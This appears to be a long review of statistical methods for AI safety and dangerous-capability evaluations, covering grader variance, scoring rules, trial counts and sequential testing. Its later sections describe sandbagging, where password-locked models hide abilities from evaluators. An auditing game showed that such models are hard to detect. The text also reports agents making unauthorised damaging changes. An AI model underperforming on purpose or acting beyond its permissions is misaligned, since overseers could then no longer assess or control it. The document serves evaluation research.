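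Higher temperatures make refusals less consistent. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. The average share of requests whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

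Some of this variation comes from the choice of labels. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests that changed label across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The figure also depends on the number of attempts, since a single differing response in 20 counts as a change. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with 89% falling below Larsen's stability threshold, compared with 22% of hacking requests. Larger models may behave differently.

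Temperature has a weaker and less regular effect on the average rate of unsafe responses. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sampled one small model repeatedly, and it failed in 5.5% of responses at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Broadwater then tested four models on about 90 prompts at temperatures from 0 to 0.8. The failure rate stayed broadly stable for three of them and fell from about 8% to 3% for the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B.

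That fall is probably weak evidence about safety. Broadwater counted garbled text as a failure, and at temperature zero it made up 6.1 of GPT-OSS's roughly 8 points. Harmful answers and failures to refuse made up less than 2 points, so fewer garbled responses must account for at least 3 of the 5 points it lost. A shorter version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), claims that failures also increase with temperature in the comparison of models. The longer version, which gives confidence intervals for each model, doesn't support that as a general rule.

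### The grader

A program can check whether a model found a hidden piece of text, but deciding whether an answer is harmful or a laboratory plan would work takes judgment. Evaluators often leave that judgment to another language model, and the instructions they give it become part of the test.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much a grader's instructions affect its judgments of harmful output. Six models each responded once to each of 400 HarmBench requests for harmful material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded all the responses under 12 versions of its instructions. The versions shared a definition of harm but differed in whether they had the grader examine each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

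DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the grading instructions, although the responses being graded stayed the same. Rewording the instructions while keeping their structure and use of a persona moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points across the 12 versions. Zhang had no human labels to compare the grades with, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

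Copyright requests caused most of the variation between versions. They made up a quarter of the set, and their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10 points. Rates varied much less for the subjects that matter most in dangerous-capability work, by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. But the average rate for chemical and biological requests was only 5.5%, so a 4.3-point swing could change the conclusion of a test with a low cut-off.

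Messing's analysis of AILuminate, another test of harmful output, used 141 responses from four models, scored by three graders. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between graders about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but its interaction with the grader accounted for 12.4%, meaning that a wording could make one grader stricter and another more lenient. Zhang's main experiment used one grader, so those shifts could not average out, which may be why its result seems to conflict with Messing's.

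Adding graders helps more than rerunning the same one. Messing projected that using three wordings and three graders would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader and one wording. Five wordings, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as one grader and one wording, and reduce the error by only another 5%. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the graders share, and finding such a mistake requires responses labelled by people.

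A grader can also label identical responses differently. In Larsen's data, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times to each of 154 requests at temperature zero, but the grader gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. For Llama, this happened with one request out of 643. At least nine of the 81 apparent changes in Qwen's behaviour at temperature zero therefore came from the grader.

None of these grader figures comes from a capability test. A grader scoring a laboratory plan might be more or less sensitive to its instructions than one judging harm, so the evaluator would have to measure that sensitivity separately.

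### Average or best format near a cut-off

Suppose a model averages 48% over all reasonable formats on a capability test with a cut-off of 50%. Suppose also that format is the only source of noise, and that it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is more than we would expect from Messing's four clean MMLU variants, but close to the 3.5 points that Messing estimated for harnesses on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

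A test that uses one randomly chosen format flags the model if the error is at least 2 points, which happens about 25% of the time. If the evaluator tries eight independent formats and keeps the best score, the model goes unflagged only if all eight errors are below 2 points. The probability of this is 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so the test flags the model about 90% of the time. Averaging the eight scores instead reduces the standard deviation to 3/√8, or about 1.06 points, and the test flags the model only about 3% of the time.

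The table adds a model well below the cut-off and one slightly above it.

| Model's average over formats | One random format flags it | Mean of eight flags it | Best of eight flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2% | Almost never | 17% |
| 48% | 25% | 3% | 90% |
| 52% | 75% | 97% | Almost always |

Messing gives the expected gain from keeping the best of K scores as the standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight draws that maximum is about 1.42, so the best score here averages 52.3%. With a hundred formats, the best score would average about 55.5%. This formula holds only if the formats are independent, and eight near-copies of one prompt would give almost no gain.

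If the capability threshold concerns average performance, a best-of-eight score of 52.3% is an error, and the 90% flag rate is a false-alarm rate. *State of What Art?* (2024), which proposed scoring models over many prompt templates, recommends the average for developers reporting a new model's performance because it limits the influence of outliers. The average is also easier to compare between laboratories, because trying more formats makes it more precise without raising it. With best scores, a laboratory that tries a hundred formats will report a higher number than one that tries eight for the same model.

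If the threshold concerns what a determined user can obtain, the best score across formats may be the right one to use, because an attacker will keep whichever format works best, as with harnesses. *State of What Art?* recommends the maximum for a similar case, in which a developer looks for the best fixed prompt to build a product around. An attacker may also try far more than eight formats, in which case the best of eight still understates what they can obtain. Gekker and colleagues' example threshold, a 10% success rate at writing damaging code, would need to specify whose prompts the 10% refers to.

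The argument for using the best score from several attempts depends on the attacker being able to tell which attempt is best. Someone testing an exploit can see whether it works, but a novice with eight laboratory plans may be unable to tell which is sound. In that case, the average score describes the risk better.

It also depends on the best format actually being better. In a real test, part of the 3 points would be luck, because choosing the highest score favors lucky runs as well as good formats. *State of What Art?* therefore advises checking the winning prompt on new samples. If the format that scored 53% drops to 48% on fresh tasks, the extra 5 points were probably luck. If it still scores about 53%, an attacker could use that format too.

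A possible compromise is to use a high percentile of the scores across formats. In the example, the 95th percentile is 52.9%, and it does not depend on how many formats the evaluator samples. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes how to estimate such percentiles across more than 100 prompt templates from a limited number of evaluations.

Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if any run solved it, which can give a much higher score than taking the best whole run. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of GPT-4 on a set of software bugs. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the bugs, with an average of 17.9%. But the runs solved different bugs, and together they solved 32.7%. A 25% cut-off would clear the model if applied to the mean or the best run, but flag it if applied to the any-success score. The any-success rule is appropriate when an attacker can retry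 each task cheaply and tell when an attempt has worked.

Larsen found a similar effect with refusals. In 454 pairs of a model and a harmful request, the model complied at least once in 20 tries. A user would typically need about two tries to get an answer in these cases. A model that usually refuses such a request gives little protection against someone who asks again.

When scores are near the cut-off, an evaluator who chooses the scoring rule after seeing them can get almost any answer. Messing cites the 27 private versions of Llama 4 that were tested on Chatbot Arena before launch, with only the top scorer published. Developers want high scores there, but they usually hope for low ones on a dangerous-capability test. In the example, the lowest-scoring of the eight formats would average 43.7%, comfortably below the cut-off, and a developer could report only that format without falsifying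 anything. Fixing the formats and the rule for combining their scores before the test removes that choice.

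## How many trials a conclusion needs

Once an evaluator has fixed the formats and the scoring rule, the number of trials needed depends on what the test is supposed to show. Chang (2026) points out in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* that a finite run of failures never justifies saying that the probability of success is zero. A test can support the weaker claim that the model succeeds less often than some tolerable rate, p₀.

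Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML for 2026, treat this claim as a one-sided test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's success rate is p₀ or higher, and gives up the assumption only if it makes the results surprising. If the model succeeds k times in n independent trials, the chance of so few successes at a rate of exactly p₀ is

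$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_0^{\,i}\,(1-p_0)^{n-i}.$$

The evaluator concludes that the model's rate is below the tolerable rate, p₀, if a model at exactly p₀ would have a 5% chance or less of scoring as low as the tested model did. This rule clears a model at exactly p₀ at most 5% of the time. The chance that a cleared model is capable may be different, because it also depends on the base rate of capable models.

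### No successes in n trials

When the model never succeeds, the sum has a single term, (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving gives the highest success rate that the result leaves open:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output on any of the 520, the exact upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The rule of three gives 3/520, or 0.58%.

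A success rate of 0.57% may still be too high. An attacker who can retry easily and tell when an attempt has worked would have about an even chance of succeeding within 120 tries.

A model that fails every trial in a short test could still have a true success rate well above zero. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of Google's 13 simulated attacks, but if those were independent trials, the result rules out only success rates above 21%. To rule out the 10% rate in Gekker and colleagues' example threshold, an evaluator needs 29 failures in a row.

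Requiring a model to fail every trial keeps the test short but causes false alarms. The table shows three rules that each clear a model whose true success rate is at the 10% limit no more than 5% of the time.

| Rule for clearing the model | Chance of clearing at a true rate of 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in 29 trials | 75% | 23% | 4.7% |
| At most 1 success in 46 trials | 92% | 32% | 4.8% |
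| At most 2 successes in 61 trials | 98% | 41% | 4.9% |

The shortest test flags a quarter of models whose true rate is only 1%. Doubling its length nearly eliminates those false alarms without increasing the misses. Models with a true rate of 5% remain hard to clear under every rule, because telling 5% from 10% takes far more data than telling 1% from 10%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. They report that several widely cited findings that a model lacks a capability are underpowered, meaning that the evaluations ran too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

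### What a clean sheet is worth

Decision-makers can't tell from an upper bound how far to change their minds. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet, a test with no harmful outputs. Kaur's single-author preprint covers harmful outputs rather than capability, and Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new.

Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output at an elevated rate p with one that does so at half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. A clean sheet on n independent prompts has the likelihood ratio

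$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

With 520 prompts and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one from 50% to about 44%. At an elevated rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%. A test with no harmful responses is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a model with the elevated rate would probably have produced none either.

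The table gives the number of trials Kaur calculates for four standards of evidence. We added the 10% column, using the same formulas, because capability thresholds may involve rates that high.

| What a clean sheet achieves | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 13 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 29 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
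| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 43 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 86 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most a developer could feasibly run, and every entry in the last column exceeds that limit. The largest of the eight public test sets in the preprint has 2,100 items. How far the odds need to fall depends on the starting odds and the loss ratio.

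Comparing two models' rates takes more trials than putting a limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur also asks when finding no harmful outputs is stronger evidence than finding exactly one. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong if the elevated rate is 0.133%. One harmful output then multiplies the odds by about 1.41, and none divides them by the same factor, a likelihood ratio of 0.71. The rate at which the two results are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so it falls to about 0.0007% with 100,000 prompts. The table shows Kaur's figures for 520 prompts as likelihood ratios.

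| Elevated rate | Ratio for a clean sheet | Ratio for exactly one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur describes a run with no harmful outputs as the stronger evidence above the crossing rate, but in the top two rows a single harmful output also favours the lower rate. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate would produce between two and three, so a single one is reassuring. A run with no harmful outputs outweighs a harmful output that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and twice that.

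If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one verified success is enough to show that it can do the test task. A set of trials with no successes is only weak evidence that it can't, because a model that succeeds only rarely would usually produce the same result.

### From harmful outputs to capability

To use this framework for capability, an evaluator has to count successes at a task instead of harmful outputs, and test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The elevated rate becomes the success rate of a model at the capability threshold. The lower rate becomes the success rate of a model safely below the threshold, and it need not be half the elevated rate. The tasks should represent what an attacker would attempt.

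If the threshold is a 10% success rate, the number of trials required falls to a few dozen. But each trial may cost far more than a prompt. Pilditch (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that single tasks in some agentic benchmarks use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

A better procedure can do more than a larger number of trials. Kaur generalises the formula by replacing the two rates with q₁, the chance that the procedure succeeds against a model with the dangerous property, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against a model without it:

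$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose an expert's attempt to bring out a capability succeeds with 90% of capable models and 10% of others. One failed attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If each prompt in a fixed set has a success rate of 0.1% with capable models and 0.05% with others, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide equally strong evidence.

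Suppose instead that the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against capable models and 85% of the time against the rest. Five independent failures give a ratio of (0.10/0.15)⁵, or about 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than the single failure above. If both rates were 90%, the evaluator would learn nothing from a failure. This is why Kaur considers attack success rates a poor measure of a test's value. They show how often a procedure succeeds, but not how much more often it succeeds against capable models than against the rest.

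q₀ is high when the test task is easier than the real activity or when a weak model can pass by guessing. Kaur's rates are illustrative. To measure q₁, an evaluator needs a reference model as a positive control, and q₀ is even harder to estimate.

### Related trials

All of these formulas assume independent trials. Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, since a model that fails the first is more likely to fail the rest. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

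$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}},$$

where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ is the correlation between trials in a group.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 10 attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, for 500 trials. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) cites a ρ of 0.48 from ClawsBench, a benchmark for AI agents doing office work. If the evaluator borrows that figure, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.48 = 5.32, and the 500 trials carry about as much information as 94 independent ones. If the model never succeeds, the upper bound on its success rate is then about 3%, not the 0.6% that 500 independent trials would give. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-success formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

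Extra attempts at the same tasks soon add little information. With 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.48 between attempts at the same task, even unlimited attempts are equivalent to no more than 50/0.48, or about 104, independent trials. Adding new tasks helps more, provided they aren't paraphrases of the old ones.

Repeated attempts are still necessary when testing whether a model can ever do a particular task. Khurdi ran AI agents on tasks in simulated business software and recorded when they made unauthorised, damaging changes. This measures behaviour rather than capability, but the arithmetic is the same. The most capable model did damage on one task in about 16% of runs, so a single run would miss it 84% of the time. An evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

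Published results do not always make clear what counts as a trial. In the Claude 2 report that Kaur discusses, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found that four prompts produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. It did not report how many responses were worse. Readers can estimate that 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts produce such a response, but they can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

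An adaptive campaign, in which a tester plans each attempt using the results of the last, is an extreme case of related trials. Kaur counts an expert's hundred linked probes as one trial. If the expert is following the wrong idea, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Treating those failures as independent would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate. Treating them as one trial gives 1 − 0.05, or 95%, which barely limits it. Five separate failed campaigns, each with a new operator or seed and no shared information, would lower the bound to 45%.

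One failed expert testing campaign can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability if such campaigns nearly always succeed against capable models. The bound above can greatly understate the value of expert testing because it concerns only how often such campaigns succeed.

### Stopping early

Stopping as soon as the results are clear could save an evaluator money, but it makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only if the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance.

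Suppose an evaluator plans 29 trials and will clear the model if it never succeeds. If it succeeds at least once, the evaluator extends the test to 46 trials and allows one success. If it exceeds that limit, the evaluator extends the test to 61 trials and allows two. Each rule on its own clears a model with a 10% success rate less than 5% of the time, but the three used in sequence clear it 9% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator who could go on checking forever would be certain to clear the model eventually.

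Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator chooses two success rates to tell apart, such as 1% and 10%, and tracks the probability of the results under the 1% rate divided by their probability under the 10% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The evaluator clears the model when the ratio reaches 19 and flags it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps both error rates at about 5% or lower.

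A model that never succeeds passes after 31 trials. One early success extends the test to 57 trials, and two successes can extend it to 82. A model with a true success rate of 1% takes about 40 trials on average, about a third fewer than the fixed 61-trial test, which has nearly the same error rates.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent, and this example makes their claim plausible. The saving varies with the error rates and the two success rates. *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) reports that, when the hypothesised effect doesn't exist, a related method saves 20% to 30% at an error rate of 5% and more than 50% at an error rate of 0.5%.

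Zhou and colleagues use a similar running ratio for audits in which the tester chooses what to try next. They describe it as a bet against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the starting stake is at most 5%. With the ratio above, the money passes that mark after 32 straight failures. That is only three more trials than the fixed test needs, and the tester can check after every result.

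Zhou and colleagues audit AI systems for failure modes, which are kinds of input on which a system performs below a target. In a simulation with a planted weakness, an auditor who knew where to look could prove it existed after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors following weaker, fixed plans often passed the same system. Zhou and colleagues also prove that an adaptive audit can't reliably pass a system until the auditor has used up the budget for finding a problem. An evaluator who searches adaptively for a dangerous capability can therefore stop early only after finding it. Wald's test, by contrast, can clear a model early because it draws its tasks at random from a fixed pool.

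Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, has a different stopping rule, which ends the test when the estimate is precise enough or when further trials have almost stopped improving it. In nine experiments that each planned about 2,000 trials, the rule would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. These reductions are larger than Wald's partly because the original plans were generous, with ten attempts at each of about 200 items.

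Precision rules can stop testing too early when success rates are near zero, as they often are in dangerous-capability tests. A long run of failures narrows the interval before the evaluator has had much chance to see a rare success. In simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, Pilditch's basic rule stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. A more cautious version, which requires an interval five times narrower when scores are very low, continued for 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. In other simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it only about 80% of the time, so an evaluator close to a cut-off shouldn't rely on the stated precision.

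### Several capabilities at once

Developers test for many capabilities. If a model is at the tolerable limit on ten of them, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%.

The Bonferroni correction, described in the textbook *Statistical Inference* (2016), divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten capabilities, a 5% limit on wrongly clearing a model becomes 0.5% for each test. To rule out a 10% success rate, the evaluator then needs 51 straight failures on each capability instead of 29, which is less than twice as many trials for a limit ten times as strict. According to the textbook, the correction is often too conservative because tests are rarely independent. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) defends it for experiments with many metrics because anyone can verify the calculation and it works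 with sequential monitoring.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the less strict Simes correction. It sorts the p-values from the one-sided tests and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. In the correction's basic form, meeting any of these thresholds shows only that the model lacks at least one of the ten capabilities. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) reports that the correction's error rate can slightly exceed the stated rate when the test results tend to move in opposite directions.

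Whether an evaluator needs a correction for multiple tests depends on the decision. If a developer removes safeguards separately for each capability that the test clears, the correction makes sense because each additional test adds another chance of a miss. If the developer releases a model without safeguards only when all ten tests clear it, the correction is unnecessary. A model that is capable in even one area would then be released without safeguards only if the test for that area missed it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

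The all-clear rule raises the rate of false alarms. If each test flags 5% of the models that lack the capability it measures, at least one of ten independent tests will flag about 40% of the models that lack all ten capabilities.

### When more trials stop helping

A narrow interval describes the model only as the evaluator tested it. If a weak harness cuts a model's success rate from 10% to 0.1%, a test of 520 trials has a 59% chance of no successes. The evaluator would then report an upper bound of 0.57%, which is correct for that harness but far below the 10% rate the model could reach in a better one. More trials would only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely.

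Suppose a model at the capability threshold succeeds in 10% of trials if elicitation works and in none if it doesn't, and a model without the capability never succeeds. The table shows the likelihood ratio of observing no successes for different probabilities that elicitation fails on a capable model.

| Trials without a success | Elicitation always works | Fails for 1 capable model in 20 | Fails for 1 in 10 |
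|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 0.050 | 0.100 |

After about 100 trials, only better elicitation can lower the ratio further. A decision-maker who starts from even odds and considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm needs a ratio of 0.01 before dropping safeguards. If elicitation fails for even one in 20 capable models, no number of trials can bring the ratio that low.

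A model that hides its ability presents the same problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give no upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a weaker model. Pushing it harder won't expose it, though a more discerning evaluator might. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often models hide abilities, but any rate above zero sets a minimum for the likelihood ratio, as a weak harness does.

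*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little of their models' capabilities and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters.

The choice of tasks limits the conclusion too. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski ask when success or failure on a limited set of tests can support a claim about a much larger family of tasks. Suppose a model can exploit only one rare type of software flaw, which accounts for one in 1,000 of the tasks an evaluator might sample. A random test of 520 tasks has a 59% chance of including none of that type. The test would then correctly indicate that the model's average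 success rate is low, but it would not show that the model could help an attacker whose target has that flaw.

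## Estimating how often the test is wrong

To estimate how often a capability test misses capable models and how often it flags models that aren't capable, an evaluator has to run it on reference models whose ability is already clear from another source. If an evaluator instead labels a model capable whenever it passes a hacking test, that test will appear to flag 100% of capable models, however bad it is.

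Partial circularity is harder to notice. When Google's experts judged that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of the critical level, they reviewed both the simulated attacks and the score that had triggered the alert. An evaluator who checked the alert against such verdicts would tend to overstate its accuracy, because the alert had influenced the verdicts.

A fully independent standard can mislead in the other direction if it makes mistakes. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are capable, and the test classifies 90% of each group correctly. Suppose the evaluator grades it against a second test that is just as accurate and errs independently. The second test labels 260 models capable, and the first test flags only 170 of those. The first test's sensitivity therefore appears to be 65% when it is 90%.

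Doctors face the same difficulty. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* explains that the definitive procedure for diagnosing a disease may be invasive, risky or expensive, which makes it impractical and unethical to use on people who seem healthy. For dangerous capabilities, the definitive procedure would be to let someone attempt the harm, so evaluators have to use substitutes, each of which leaves part of the error unmeasured.

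### Models built with a known ability

Researchers can make a reference model by training a capable model to perform badly unless its prompt contains a password. They can use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, while an evaluator without the password sees only weak performance. The locked model serves as a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test is meant to find, so it counts as a miss if the test clears the model.

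*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used password-locked models to measure how well people can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were hiding an ability. Two were sandbaggers. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. Of the three benign models, two had odd but harmless habits of speech, and the third was a small model padded to look larger.

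The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which test a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. Both teams had already played a trial game with five simpler models.

| Round | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models cleared | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
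| Final game, no training | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, training allowed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Before the blue team could train the models, it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Training showed that the team was wrong about Cedar and allowed it to clear one benign model, but by then it had abandoned its correct verdict on Oak. The red team had chosen some of the harmless habits because they might set off detectors, so ordinary models would probably cause fewer false alarms. The rules also rewarded confident verdicts, and Taylor and colleagues think this led the blue team to overstate its confidence.

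These figures can't serve as error rates. Catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate rates from ten models and a single blue team.

Their result on training is more useful. The blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a test task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak, but the researchers found after the game that it raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points. Some benign models also improved, including one that gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

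This ambiguity matters less for a capability test, because the evaluator wants to know what the model can do, regardless of what held it back before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, rather than rely on detecting it.

The evaluator needs to know whether the training revealed an ability or taught one. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training raised it by 35. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying the moves. Keeping the best-scoring version can also raise the score by luck, as choosing the best prompt format can. An evaluator could measure these effects by giving the same training to models that lack the ability and counting how many then reach the cut-off.

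The method is also limited in practice because the evaluator needs a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which may not exist. A demonstration from a different task improved Cedar's performance but not that of Oak, which hid only one skill.

Taylor and colleagues also caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that has its own reasons to underperform. But a model that reasons about hiding its ability might reveal this in its reasoning. Researchers still rely on models made to underperform. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) recovered suppressed answers by switching off selected parts of four models, and every model they tested had been told or trained to underperform. A good result on such models shows that a procedure catches this kind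 of hiding, but nobody knows how common other kinds are.

An evaluator can check for both weak elicitation and sandbagging with a positive control, which means giving the whole test, including the harness, to a model known to be capable of the real task. But the result holds only for that test. Kaur points out that an elicitation rate depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat considered and the sampling method, so changing the harness requires a new measurement.

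### Models known to lack the ability

To estimate specificity, an evaluator needs reference models that can't do the dangerous task, but a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. Taylor and colleagues faced this problem when they built their benign models. They couldn't reliably tell whether a model that had got worse had lost an ability or had learned to show it only sometimes, so they barred benign models from losing more than 5 points on any task in the game. Two benign models lost about 10 points on the hacking challenges, and the red team had to leave those pairings out. Removing a dangerous skill by further training doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a shallow attempt can suppress the skill without removing it.

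Small, old models are safer choices, but they make the test look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example of formats with a 3-point error and a 50% cut-off, a test with one format flags 2% of models that average 44% and 25% of models that average 48%. If the capability threshold is an average of 50%, neither group is capable. An evaluator who used only the weaker group would report a specificity of 98% for a test that wrongly flags a quarter of the models just below the threshold. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. It also inflates sensitivity when the capable reference models are far above the threshold.

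### Trials with people

Kaur borrows the rule from medical trials that a stand-in measurement supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. For biology tests, the closest outcome anyone can safely measure is whether novices get further in a laboratory with a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.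 The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

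One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, to which Anthropic had given stricter safeguards. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), this was partly because novices in Anthropic's own trials had done notably better with the model's help at tasks related to acquiring bioweapons. The laboratory result can't show that this flag was a false alarm.

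One reason is the trial's size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

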